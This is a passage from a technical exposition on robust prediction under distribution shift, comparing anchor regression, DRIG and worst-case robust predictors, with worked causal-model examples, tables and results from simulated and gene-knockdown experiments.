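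REx has a more serious weakness when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose the outcome's noise $N_Y$ has variance 3 in the environment with $s^2=0$ but still has variance 1 in the environment with $s^2=1$. The two risks are now $3(1-b)^2+b^2$ and $(1-b)^2+2b^2$. They are equal at $b=0.59$, and the first version of REx gives this weight for every $\lambda_{\min}\le 0$. With a noise variance of 1, its risk at $s^2=100$ is about 35. REx uses only the total risk in each environment, where the extra noise hides the effect of the shift. DRIG's basic guarantee does not apply here either, because neither environment has the smaller noise in every direction.

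Anchor regression avoids this problem if $A$ is observed. Londschien proves that its guarantee requires only that the noise be uncorrelated with the anchor, so the size of the noise may differ between environments. In this example, $A$ has an average variance of $\tfrac12$ across the two environments, and $\gamma=200$ gives $b=0.019$. The guaranteed risk is 1.96, but this is for an environment with the average noise variance of 2. In an environment with a noise variance of 3, a shift of variance 100 would give a risk of 2.92.

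### Rare shifts

The average training shift can be a poor summary when a few environments are very different from the others. Londschien gives an example with two covariates. In 90% of the training data the first covariate shifts up or down by 1, and in the other 10% the second covariate shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both covariates, since $0.9\times1 = 0.1\times9$. Protecting against the rare shift therefore requires $\gamma\ge10$, and the ellipsoid then also includes shifts of 3 in the first covariate, which never occurred. Guarding against them makes the predictor less accurate in common environments.

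Londschien replaces the average of the squared explained part with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. With $\alpha=0.1$ the rare shift gets full weight, and $\gamma=1$ is enough to cover it. The permitted shifts form a union of ellipsoids, one for each way of reweighting the training data within the limit that $\alpha$ sets. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$, so its shape depends on the individual shifts instead of their average.

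This flexibility brings no benefit when the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian. In that case CVaR anchor regression gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, but estimates it less precisely. The method also addresses only stronger shifts in known directions, because reweighting the training data cannot add new directions.

### Nonlinear predictors

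All these guarantees depend on the error responding to a shift in proportion to its size. One can insert a nonlinear predictor into the anchor regression objective, but the proof then no longer applies. Consider the predictor

$$g(X) = X_1 + 0.1\,(X_2-X_1)^2$$

in the three-variable model with Gaussian noise. By symmetry its error is uncorrelated with $A$, so the explained part is zero for every $\gamma$. Yet its risk is $1 + 0.03(2+s^2)^2$, which rises from 1.27 in training to 313 at $s^2=100$. The objective would remain at 1.27 even with $\gamma=100$.

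Sola and colleagues keep the guarantee by assuming that the model is linear after a nonlinear transformation of the covariates. Their method first learns this transformation with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data, and then applies DRIG to the compressed variables. It needs to recover the true transformation only up to an invertible linear map and a constant offset, which don't affect the result. If the noise and the shifts are elliptical and the average shift affects the outcome only through the transformed covariates, the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case risk among all functions with a finite mean square. Sola and colleagues believe this is the first such result for shifts of limited strength in a nonlinear setting. However, the shifts must be additive in the transformed variables, which is hard to check from the original covariates.

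In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) use anchor boosting, which fits many small decision trees in sequence, each chosen to reduce the anchor regression objective. They state that the guarantee for linear models does not carry over, apart from a very preliminary result for unlimited $\gamma$, so they rely on the intuition that more uniform errors across environments will make a predictor more robust. The CVaR version also works with boosted trees and neural networks, but Londschien notes that a robustness guarantee for them would need a separate analysis.

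## How large is the error when shifts come in directions never observed?

Anchor regression and DRIG measure how a predictor's error responds to the training shifts and scale that response up. If a future intervention moves the covariates in a direction in which the training data never varied, these methods have no measured response to scale up. The training data may still rule out many causal models, but the worst-case risk is only partially identified, with one possible value for each model that fits the data. An analyst can choose the predictor that does best under the least favourable of these models, and the risk that remains measures the error due to the missing environments.

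### Two models with the same training data

Suppose again that the training environments differ only in $X_1$ and that the analyst does not know the graph. The data then fit both the original model and the earlier rival, in which $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$:

$$X_2 := X_1 + M + A, \qquad Y := \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + N'.$$

Here $M$ has variance 2, $N'$ has variance $1/2$, all noises are Gaussian, and the shift $A$ is zero in training. If a later environment shifts $X_2$ with variance $s^2$, the risk of $f_b$ is

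$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + s^2b^2 \quad\text{(effect)}, \qquad (1-b)^2 + b^2 + s^2\big(\tfrac12-b\big)^2 \quad\text{(cause)}.$$

The training risk, $(1-b)^2+b^2$, is the same in both models. The last terms differ because $Y$ moves with the shift only in the rival.

An analyst who cannot tell the models apart has to judge each weight by the larger of its two risks. Below $b=1/4$ the rival gives the larger risk, and this risk falls as $b$ rises. Above $b=1/4$ the original gives the larger risk, whose slope at $b=1/4$ is $s^2/2-1$. For $s^2>2$ this slope is positive, so the larger risk is smallest at exactly $b=1/4$, where it equals

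$$\frac{9}{16}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{s^2}{16} = 0.625 + \frac{s^2}{16}.$$

For weaker shifts the best choice is $b=1/(2+s^2)$, the same as if the original model were known to be true.

At $s^2=100$ this is the 6.9 found earlier, compared with 25.5 for $b=1/2$ and 26 for $b=0$, so hedging cuts it by almost three quarters. But an analyst who knew which model was true could keep the risk below 1 in either case, whereas the risk of the compromise grows without limit as $s^2$ increases.

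No other method avoids this growth, even with nonlinear predictors and unlimited training data. To see why, let $A$ be Gaussian with variance 100. In both models $X_2-X_1$ is then independent of $X_1$ and has variance 102, so the covariates have the same distribution. Imagine that chance selects the original model with probability 0.51 and the rival with probability 0.49. Since the covariates carry no information about which model was selected, the conditional mean of $Y$ is the weighted average of the two models' conditional means:

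$$X_1 + \Big(\frac{0.51}{102} + \frac{0.49}{2}\Big)(X_2-X_1) = X_1 + \tfrac14(X_2-X_1).$$

This is the predictor with $b=1/4$. Its risk is 6.875 in both models, and no function of the covariates has a lower average risk, so every other predictor has a risk of at least 6.875 in one of the models. The same argument works for any $s^2>2$ if the original model has probability $\tfrac12+1/s^2$. It also shows that covariates collected in the new environment would not help without their outcomes.

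### A whole line of models

The two models belong to a larger family. For any number $c$, let

$$X_2 := X_1 + M + A, \qquad Y := (1-c)X_1 + cX_2 + N_c,$$

with $M = N_Y+N_2$ and $N_c = (1-c)N_Y - cN_2$. Without a shift of $X_2$, substituting the first assignment into the second gives $Y = X_1+N_Y$ for every $c$, so all these models fit the training data. The original model corresponds to $c=0$ and the rival to $c=\tfrac12$. For other values of $c$, a hidden common cause makes the two noise terms $M$ and $N_c$ correlated. The risk of $f_b$ is now

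$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + s^2(c-b)^2.$$

If $c$ can be any number, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk whenever $s^2$ is positive. To keep the risk finite, suppose that $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the risks at $s^2=100$ for three predictors and three of the models.

| Weight $b$ on $X_2$ | Risk if $c=0$ | Risk if $c=\tfrac12$ | Risk if $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26 | 101 |
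| 1/4 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 56.9 |
| 1/2 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |

The best weight is now $b=1/2$, with a worst-case risk of $\tfrac12+s^2/4$. Allowing the models between $c=\tfrac12$ and $c=1$ raises the lowest achievable worst-case risk from 6.9 to 25.5 and changes the predictor that attains it, even though the training data are the same.

### What the training shifts reveal

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, carry out this calculation for linear models with any number of covariates. In environment $e$ they assume

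$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top}X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ is independent of the noise pair $(\eta,\xi)$, whose distribution never changes. The vector $\beta^*$ contains the causal coefficients. Because $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, the model allows hidden common causes, and it also allows covariates that are effects of $Y$. One training environment, numbered 0, serves as a reference and has no shift. (If every environment has a shift, one can choose any of them as the reference and measure the others relative to it.)

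The vector $A_e$ measures the resulting shift in the covariates, regardless of which assignment the intervention changed. In the running example, the intervention acts only on $X_1$, but $X_2$ shifts by the same amount, so the training shifts lie along the direction $(1,1)$.

Comparing a shifted environment with the reference gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^*.$$

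The left side comes from the data, and so does the matrix on the right, as the difference between the covariates' second moments in the two environments. The equation determines $\beta^*$ only along the directions in which the training shifts vary. Let $\mathcal S$ be the space that these directions span, $\mathcal S^\perp$ the space of all directions perpendicular to it, and $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ the part of $\beta^*$ in $\mathcal S$. The training data then fit every coefficient vector

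$$\beta^{\mathcal S}+\alpha, \qquad \alpha\in\mathcal S^\perp,$$

provided that the covariance between $\eta$ and $\xi$ and the variance of $\xi$ change to compensate. Kostin and colleagues call such parameters observationally equivalent. In the example, the equation reveals only that the two causal coefficients sum to 1. The identified part is $\beta^{\mathcal S}=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which happens to be the rival model, and the line of models parametrised by $c$ consists of the vectors $(1-c,\,c)$.

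One can derive the same line without a causal model. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) look for coefficients at which the difference between a linear predictor's risks in two training environments has zero slope. If $X_1$ has variance 1 in one environment and 10 in the other, every pair of coefficients that sums to 1 satisfies this condition. They note that such ambiguity arises naturally when interventions affect only some of the covariates. Their guarantee covers a set of distributions that expands as a parameter $\gamma$ grows, but only along the differences between the two environments. In this example, even an unlimited $\gamma$ adds no shift of $X_2$ to the set.

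### Three terms in the worst-case robust risk

To make the problem finite, Kostin and colleagues assume that the causal coefficients satisfy $\|\beta^*\|\le C$ for a number $C$ that the analyst chooses. By Pythagoras, the unidentified part $\alpha$ then has length at most

$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}.$$

They also need a limit on future shifts, which they divide into observed and unobserved directions:

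$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the mean squared shift in every direction is at most the value given by the right side. The matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes shifts within $\mathcal S$. The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors in $\mathcal S^\perp$, one for each new direction, and $\gamma'$ limits the strength of the shifts along them.

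For each model that fits the training data, a predictor has a worst-case risk over these shifts. The largest of these values is its worst-case robust risk. For a predictor with coefficients $\beta$ it equals

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2 \;+\; \gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta) \;+\; R_0(\beta).$$

The last term is the risk in the reference environment. The middle term penalizes predictions that respond to observed shifts differently from how the outcome does. In the running example it is proportional to $(1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2$, so it is zero when the weights sum to 1. The training data determine both terms, and anchor regression already includes them.

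The first term is new. A shift along a new direction moves the outcome by an amount that depends on $\alpha$ and the prediction by an amount that depends on $R^\top\beta$. The least favourable $\alpha$ has length $C_{\ker}$ and points opposite to $R^\top\beta$, so the outcome and prediction move apart. The error then changes by up to $C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|$ per unit of shift. The first term is the square of this amount multiplied by $\gamma'$.

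The first term is at least $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2$ for every predictor, so the best achievable worst-case robust risk grows at least in proportion to $\gamma'$ unless $C_{\ker}=0$. Once shifts in unseen directions dominate, doubling their strength $\gamma'$ roughly doubles this risk. Stronger shifts in observed directions are less harmful, because the best achievable risk levels off as $\gamma$ grows.

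With $C=1$, the example allows exactly the models with $c$ between 0 and 1, and $C_{\ker}=1/\sqrt2$. A shift of $X_2$ alone lies halfway between the observed direction $(1,1)$ and the unobserved direction $(-1,1)$. If the predictor's weights sum to 1, the shift's component along $(1,1)$ has no effect on the error. A shift of variance $s^2$ then corresponds to $\gamma'=s^2/2$, and the theorem gives the same minimum as the direct calculation, $\tfrac12+s^2/4$ at $b=1/2$.

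### Why the best predictor ignores unseen directions

A predictor that uses an unseen direction a little, so that $r=\|R^\top\beta\|$ is small but positive, may have lower risk in the reference environment. Expanding the first term shows what this costs:

$$\gamma'(C_{\ker}+r)^2 = \gamma'C_{\ker}^2 + 2\gamma'C_{\ker}\,r + \gamma'r^2.$$

If the data determined the causal coefficients fully, $C_{\ker}$ would be zero and only the $r^2$ would remain. A tiny $r$ would then add negligible error, and using the direction slightly would usually help. With $C_{\ker}>0$, the added error is roughly proportional to $r$ when $r$ is small. The benefit is also at most proportional to $r$, so once $2\gamma'C_{\ker}$ exceeds the rate at which the other terms fall, the best choice is exactly $r=0$. The lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of coefficients, sets some of them to exactly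 zero for the same reason. The larger $C_{\ker}$ is, the weaker the unseen shift at which $r=0$ becomes the best choice.

In the running example, least squares already gives $b=1/2$ and ignores the direction $(-1,1)$, so no threshold is visible. To see one, let $N_2$ have variance $1/4$ instead of 1, which makes $X_2$ a more precise signal of $Y$. Suppose also that shifts of $X_1$ can be arbitrarily strong, so that the weights must sum to 1. The reference risk is then $(1-b)^2+b^2/4$, with a minimum at $b=0.8$. With $c$ between 0 and 1 and $b\ge\tfrac12$, the least favourable model is $c=0$, and the worst-case robust risk is

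$$(1-b)^2+\tfrac14b^2+s^2b^2.$$

The best weight $b$ is $1/(1.25+s^2)$ as $s^2$ rises from 0 to 0.75, and it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over that range. It stays at 0.5 for larger $s^2$, because below $b=\tfrac12$ the least favourable model becomes $c=1$ and lowering $b$ further would increase the risk.

| Shift variance $s^2$ | Best weight $b$ | Lowest worst-case robust risk | Same risk for $b=0.8$ |
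|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 25.3 | 64.2 |

The predictor $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ uses both covariates, but its value does not change when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Once $s^2$ exceeds 0.75, the choice of predictor no longer depends on how strong the unseen shifts are. An analyst who is confident that $s^2$ is above this threshold can therefore choose the predictor without knowing $s^2$ more precisely, although its worst-case risk still depends on $s^2$.

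### How anchor regression and least squares compare

In the modified example, least squares gives the weight $b=0.8$ shown in the last column. Anchor regression gives the same weight for every $\gamma$, because the training shifts are all along $(1,1)$ and contain no information about how to divide the weight between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The risk of both methods rises by 0.64 for each unit of $s^2$, compared with 0.25 for the best predictor above the threshold.

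Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. The worst-case robust risk of anchor regression grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate

$$\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta_{\text{anchor}}\|\big)^2,$$

and the rate for least squares has the same form with its own coefficients. Above the threshold, the best possible rate is $C_{\ker}^2$. Anchor regression is nearly optimal when the unseen shifts are very weak, since it is exactly optimal at $\gamma'=0$ and the best predictor changes only gradually from there. For stronger ones, its disadvantage depends on how much its coefficients rely on the new directions, which they tend to do when hidden common causes make those directions useful for prediction in training. DRIG has the same weakness, because it too chooses its coefficients without considering shifts outside $\mathcal S$.

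Anchor regression can even do worse than least squares. If the training shifts act on $X_2$ alone, as in the earlier examples of anchor regression, where the shift and all noises have variance 1, the data determine that the causal coefficient of $X_2$ is 0 but do not determine that of $X_1$. Least squares gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.67. Anchor regression with $\gamma=100$ raises this to 0.99, because it reduces the weight on $X_2$ and only $X_1$ is available to replace it.

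Suppose a future environment moves $X_1$ by one unit while $X_2$ stays in place. With $C=1$, the causal coefficient of $X_1$ could be as low as $-1$, if a hidden common cause produced the positive association in training. The outcome would then fall by 1, while the prediction would rise by 0.67 for least squares and 0.99 for anchor regression. The squared gaps are 2.8 and 4.0, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores $X_1$. If the unseen shift never occurs, however, predictors that ignore $X_1$ do worse. Their worst-case risk under shifts of $X_2$ up to variance 100 is at least 1.96, about twice the 0.99 for anchor regression.

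### A test on simulated data

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on Gaussian data with 15 covariates and seven training environments. One environment was the reference, and each of the other six shifted the covariate means in a random direction, so the training shifts spanned six of the 15 dimensions. The researchers first chose the causal coefficients at random and kept them unchanged on those six dimensions. On the other nine, they made the coefficients as unfavourable as possible by pointing them opposite to those that least squares would estimate from the noise correlations.

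In one test, Kostin and colleagues shifted the new environment only in observed directions, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 10. The risk of least squares increased linearly with $\gamma$, while the risks of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off. In the other test, they fixed $\gamma$ at 40 and added shifts in two new directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. The risk of all three methods increased linearly with $\gamma'$, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. The vertical axis of the published plot runs from about 0.5 to 1.25 for the first test and from 0 to 15 for the second, even though $\gamma'$ is at most a twentieth of $\gamma$ in the second test.

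These simulations confirm that one can compute the predictor from samples, but their design favours it. The data came from the assumed linear model, with adversarially chosen coefficients. The worst-case robust method was also given the correct value of $\gamma'$, and anchor regression the correct value of $\gamma$.

### A test on gene-knockdown data

The second experiment used measurements of gene activity in single human cells, where the linear model is not guaranteed to hold. The data, from Replogle and colleagues (2022), cover 622 genes in 162,751 cells of the K562 line. Some cells are undisturbed. In others, CRISPR interference suppresses one gene, and each suppressed gene defines an interventional environment.

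Kostin and colleagues restricted the analysis to 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells. Each gene served once as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as covariates, which gave 28 prediction problems. For each problem they built three training sets, each containing the 10,691 undisturbed cells and 20 cells in which one of the three covariate genes was suppressed. The knockdowns of the other two covariates were unseen.

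Cells from the unseen knockdowns made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of each test set, and the rest were new cells from the training knockdown. To vary the strength of the shift, the cells from each knockdown were ranked by how far the suppressed gene's activity was from its average in undisturbed cells. The test sets with the mildest shift used only the 10% of cells closest to that average, and those with the strongest shift used the closest 90%.

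The comparison included least squares, anchor regression, DRIG, the worst-case robust predictor and invariant causal prediction, which searches for covariates that form an invariant set across the training environments. The results are squared errors averaged over the 28 outcomes and three training sets.

| Unseen share of test cells | Ranking of the methods |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG do best |
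| 33%, 67% and 100% | The worst-case robust predictor does best; anchor regression and DRIG do worse than least squares |

The advantage of the worst-case robust predictor grew with the unseen share. Its error stayed relatively stable as the knockdowns became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably. All plotted errors lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.5, so the methods differ much less here than in the simulation or in the running example at $s^2=100$.

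Anchor regression and DRIG performed worse than least squares when only a third of the test cells came from unseen knockdowns. In the example with training shifts of $X_2$, this happens because avoiding one covariate makes the methods rely more on another. The same could have happened here, since one gene is suppressed in each training set and the methods could rely on the two correlated genes instead, but the published error rates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

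All problems used the same settings, with $\gamma=50$ for the three methods that need it and $C_{\ker}=1$ for the worst-case robust predictor. Because the settings were not selected separately for each gene, tuning is less likely to explain the ranking. But the test error is averaged over knockdowns and is not a worst-case risk, so the experiment supports the predictor's usefulness more than the guarantee's accuracy.

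### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The analyst has to choose $C$, because the training data place no limit on the unidentified coefficients. In the original running example, with shifts of $X_2$ up to $s^2=100$, the best predictor is $b=1/2$ for any $C$ that leaves some ambiguity, but the guarantee rises from 7.5 for $C=0.8$ to 25.5 for $C=1$ and 175.5 for $C=2$. If the original model is true, the guarantee of 7.5 is false. The model's causal coefficients, $(1,0)$, have length 1, so $C=0.8$ excludes them, and the actual risk is 25.5.

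The units of measurement matter as well. If $X_2$ is recorded in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger and its coefficient ten times smaller, so a limit on the length of the coefficient vector allows much larger effects of $X_2$. With $C=1$ in the new units, $c$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.98, and the predictor that ignores the unseen direction gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.99 in the old units instead of 0.5, even though the system is the same. The norm bound is therefore a substantive assumption about which effects are plausible, and it makes most sense when the covariates share a natural scale, as the activity levels of genes roughly do.

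Other assumptions can take its place. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, assume that the outcome's noise is independent of the causal predictor's value. The causal predictor then has the same mean squared error at every predicted value, which one can check in a single environment. On the line of models in the running example, this assumption holds only for the original and the rival ($c=0$ and $c=\tfrac12$), so it would eliminate the others and bring the best worst-case risk at $s^2=100$ back down to 6.9. Yang and colleagues select the predictor with the lowest risk among those that pass the check, and they prove that this is the causal predictor under a further orthogonality condition. In the example, the procedure selects $b=1/2$, which is right if the rival is true but has a risk of 25.5 if the original is true.

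The model of Kostin and colleagues also excludes interventions on the outcome and on hidden common causes. If a training intervention violates this assumption, the analyst can mistake an unidentified coefficient for an identified one. In the earlier version of the rival model where the anchor also acts on $Y$ and its two effects cancel, the causal coefficient of $X_2$ appears from the data to be 0, but it is $\tfrac12$. An analyst preparing for $s^2=100$ would choose $b=1/102$ and expect a risk of at most 0.99. If a later intervention shifts $X_2$ without affecting $Y$, the risk is 25.0. DRIG's guarantee allows shifts of the outcome and of hidden variables, but only in combinations that resemble those in training.

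Linearity is the limitation that Kostin and colleagues emphasise most. Every step, from identifying $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ to maximising over $\alpha$, assumes that the outcome responds to a shift in proportion to its size. They expect the results to extend to models that are linear after a nonlinear transformation of the covariates, which is how Sola and colleagues extended DRIG. Kostin and colleagues list classification and more general nonlinear models as open problems. Work on partial transportability derives similar bounds from a causal graph. This approach can handle nonlinear mechanisms, but the analyst must know the graph.

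The calculation can also help choose the next experiment. Kostin and colleagues suggest finding the model that is least favourable for the current predictor, then choosing an intervention that would reduce the resulting risk. In the running example, this means shifting $X_2$. With enough data, even a weak shift in one additional training environment would determine $c$. If $c$ turned out to be 0, the best worst-case risk at $s^2=100$ would fall from 25.5 to 0.99.

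## What must be assumed when new environments bring covariate values never seen?

In a linear model, causal coefficients learned in one region of the covariate space hold everywhere. Without linearity, the training data can exactly determine the causal predictor at observed covariate values but leave it unconstrained elsewhere. Even an analyst who has seen shifts in every direction then needs an assumption about how the outcome behaves at unobserved values.

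### The support of the covariates

The support of the covariates is the region where training data can fall. Some work on covariate shift, where only the distribution of the covariates changes, assumes that this region also contains all future data. Christiansen and colleagues drop that assumption and treat interventions that stay inside the support separately from those that leave it.

The support is a property of all covariates jointly. Let the noises in the undisturbed three-variable model be uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73), which keeps their variance at 1. Then $X_1$ lies between $-1.73$ and $1.73$, and $X_2$ between $-5.2$ and $5.2$, but $X_2 - X_1 = N_Y + N_2$ never exceeds 3.46 in absolute value. An intervention that replaces $X_2$ with an independent draw from its own training distribution can produce $X_1 = -1.5$ together with $X_2 = 4$. Each value is within its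 training range, but the pair lies outside the support, and an analyst who checked each covariate's range separately would not notice.

With Gaussian noise the support is the whole plane, so no intervention can produce values outside it. This helps little in practice because a finite sample is always bounded. Among 1,000 undisturbed records, the largest absolute value of $X_2$ is typically about 5.7, and at $s^2 = 99$ about 57% of new values are larger than that in magnitude. Christiansen and colleagues therefore consider restrictions on the causal predictor necessary in practice even when the support is unbounded.

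### Interventions that stay inside the support

Suppose the training data determine the causal predictor $f$ everywhere on the support. Christiansen and colleagues prove that distribution generalization is then possible for interventions that stay inside the support, even in nonlinear models, if the set of interventions either contains at least one confounding-removing intervention or consists only of confounding-preserving ones. In a confounding-preserving intervention, hidden variables influence the covariates through the same term as in training.

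If the set includes a confounding-removing intervention, $f$ is a minimax solution, and the analyst knows $f$ wherever a prediction will be needed. If the set has only confounding-preserving interventions, $f$ may not be minimax, but the analyst can reconstruct the missing environments from the training records. In the three-variable model, $f(X) = X_1$, so subtracting $X_1$ from $Y$ gives $N_Y$ for each record. To simulate a shift of $X_2$ by 2, the analyst adds 2 to $X_2$ in every record and leaves $Y$ unchanged, because $f$ does not depend on $X_2$. The average squared error of $f_b$ on the altered records estimates its risk under the shift, even though no training environment contained such a shift. In general, the analyst computes $Y - f(X)$, changes the covariates as the intervention would, and adds $f$ at the new covariates. The new point must lie in the support because the last step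 requires the value of $f$ there.

The premise that the data determine $f$ is strong. It fails in the earlier examples where all training shifts act on $X_1$, and in a linear Gaussian model with hidden confounding, one covariate and no external variable. The data must also determine $f$ at points of probability zero, because a hard intervention can put every record at one such point. In a contrived example from Christiansen and colleagues, $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $X_2$ equals $X_1$, except that $X_2$ is 1.5 when $X_1$ is exactly 0.5. The training data almost surely contain no record with $X_2 = 1.5$, but every record has that value under the intervention $X_1 := 0.5$. Assuming that mechanisms are continuous rules out such cases.

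### Why nothing follows outside the support

Now let $X_1$ be the only covariate, still uniform between $-1.73$ and $1.73$, and let interventions set it to any value up to 3. The causal predictor has slope 1 in the training range. Suppose its slope beyond that range is some number $m$. Every $m$ fits the training data equally well. The predictor that continues with slope 1 has an excess worst-case risk of

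$$(1-m)^2(3-\sqrt3)^2 \approx 1.61\,(1-m)^2,$$

which is 0 for $m=1$, 6.4 for $m=-1$ and 195 for $m=-10$. Choosing a different prediction at $X_1=3$ does not help, because some continuation of $f$ is arbitrarily far from that prediction too.

Christiansen and colleagues prove this for any number of covariates. Suppose $f$ may be any continuous function, and the interventions reach a region with nonempty interior outside the support. Then for every continuous predictor and every number $c$, that predictor has an excess worst-case risk of at least $c$ under some model with the observed training distribution. The result holds even if the analyst knows $f$ perfectly on the support. In some earlier examples, the causal predictor was a safe choice when the best predictor was unknown. It is unavailable here because its values outside the support are unknown.

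One response is to enlarge the support of the training data. Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation as doing this, since practitioners rotate, crop or recolour training images to cover more of the possible inputs. This works because people know the correct label of a rotated image without collecting it, but no one can supply the outcome for a patient whose blood pressure is outside the recorded range without observing it.

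### An unseen value of an external variable

A similar problem arises when the interventions act on an external variable $A$ that influences the covariates in an unknown way. Let

$$X_2 := Y + N_2 + g(A),$$

where $g$ is continuous. Suppose $A$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ in training, where $g(A) = A$, and a new environment sets $A := 2$. Even if the analyst knows that the causal predictor is linear, the training data do not determine $g(2)$. The risk of $f_b$ in the new environment is $(1-b)^2 + b^2\big(1+g(2)^2\big)$, so $g(2)^2$ takes the place of $s^2$.

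| Weight $b$ | Risk if $g(2)=0$ | Risk if $g(2)=2$ | Risk if $g(2)=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Best for that column | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization to such interventions is impossible if $g$ can be any continuous function and there is hidden confounding, even when $f$ is linear. Every predictor except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large excess risk. In the table, the causal predictor, $b=0$, is not optimal in any column, but it is the cautious choice because it is at most 0.50 worse than the best.

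Anchor regression avoids the problem by assuming that $A$ acts linearly, which gives $g(2)=2$ and hence $b=1/6$. Christiansen and colleagues use their result to argue that the method extends to nonlinear systems only under strong assumptions. They also prove that generalization to interventions on $A$ is possible if the training data determine $g$ at every value $A$ will take and determine $f$ on the support of the covariates. If the covariates leave that support, the values of $f$ on it must also determine $f$ everywhere else.

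The variable $A$ can also be a label, such as the country a record comes from. An analyst with data from ten countries cannot use continuity or linearity to infer $g$ for an eleventh, because labels have no order or distance. Christiansen and colleagues note that an unseen category can move the covariates outside their support, which can make generalization impossible. If future data come only from the ten known countries, this problem does not arise, and the analyst does not need to know $f$.

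### Function classes with only one continuation

An exact guarantee returns if the analyst assumes a class of functions in which no two members agree on the support and differ elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization is then possible for both kinds of intervention sets, however far the covariates move, as long as the data determine $f$ on the support. They give two examples of such classes:

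- all weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, such as $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, provided that no nontrivial weighted sum of them vanishes on the support;
- all differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support, with the slope they have at its edge.

The training data cannot determine which function class is right. Suppose a covariate lies between $-1$ and $1$ in training and $f(x) = x^2$ there. An analyst who assumes a quadratic function predicts 9 at $x=3$, while one who assumes a function that continues in a straight line outside that range predicts $1 + 2\cdot 2 = 5$. Both fit the training data perfectly, and the theorem gives each an exact guarantee under the assumed class. If one class is right, the analyst who assumed the other has a squared error at $x=3$ that is larger by 16 on average.

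The effect of a small estimation error also grows with distance. If the fitted slope on $X_1$ is 1.02 instead of 1, the prediction is off by at most 0.035 within the range $\pm1.73$. At $X_1=100$ it is off by 2, which adds 4 to the risk.

### A limit on the slope

Instead of fixing the continuation, one can limit how quickly $f$ changes. Let $K$ be the largest slope that $f$ can have in any direction, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a new covariate value to the nearest point of the support. Consider a predictor that equals $f$ on the support and also has slopes of at most $K$. Starting from the nearest point of the support, the predictor and $f$ can each change by at most $K\delta$, so they differ by at most $2K\delta$. If at least one intervention removes confounding, the lowest worst-case risk is the variance $V$ of the outcome noise $\xi_Y$. The three-term decomposition of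 the risk then gives

$$R(g) - R^* \;\le\; 4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\sqrt{V}.$$

The first term bounds the squared difference between the functions, and the second bounds the contribution of the correlation between that difference and the noise. If every intervention removes confounding, this correlation is zero and only the first term remains.

With $K=1$ and $V=1$, the bound is 0.44 for $\delta=0.1$ and 8 for $\delta=1$. One can compare this bound with the actual excess when $X_1$ is the only covariate and the interventions set $X_1$ to values up to $\delta$ beyond the training range. The table does this for two predictors, one that continues with slope 1 outside the range and one that stays constant there.

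| $\delta$ | Slope-1 predictor, true slope stays 1 | Slope-1 predictor, true slope becomes $-1$ | Constant predictor, either case | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 48 |

(The second case ignores a slight rounding of the corner where the slope changes.) The slope-1 predictor attains the smaller bound, $4\delta^2K^2$, so that bound cannot be tightened for the class as a whole. But the constant predictor's worst-case excess is a quarter of that, because its prediction lies halfway between the most extreme continuations. An analyst who trusts only the limit on the slope should therefore hold the prediction constant beyond the edge. Continuing the line is better only if there is reason to believe the trend persists.

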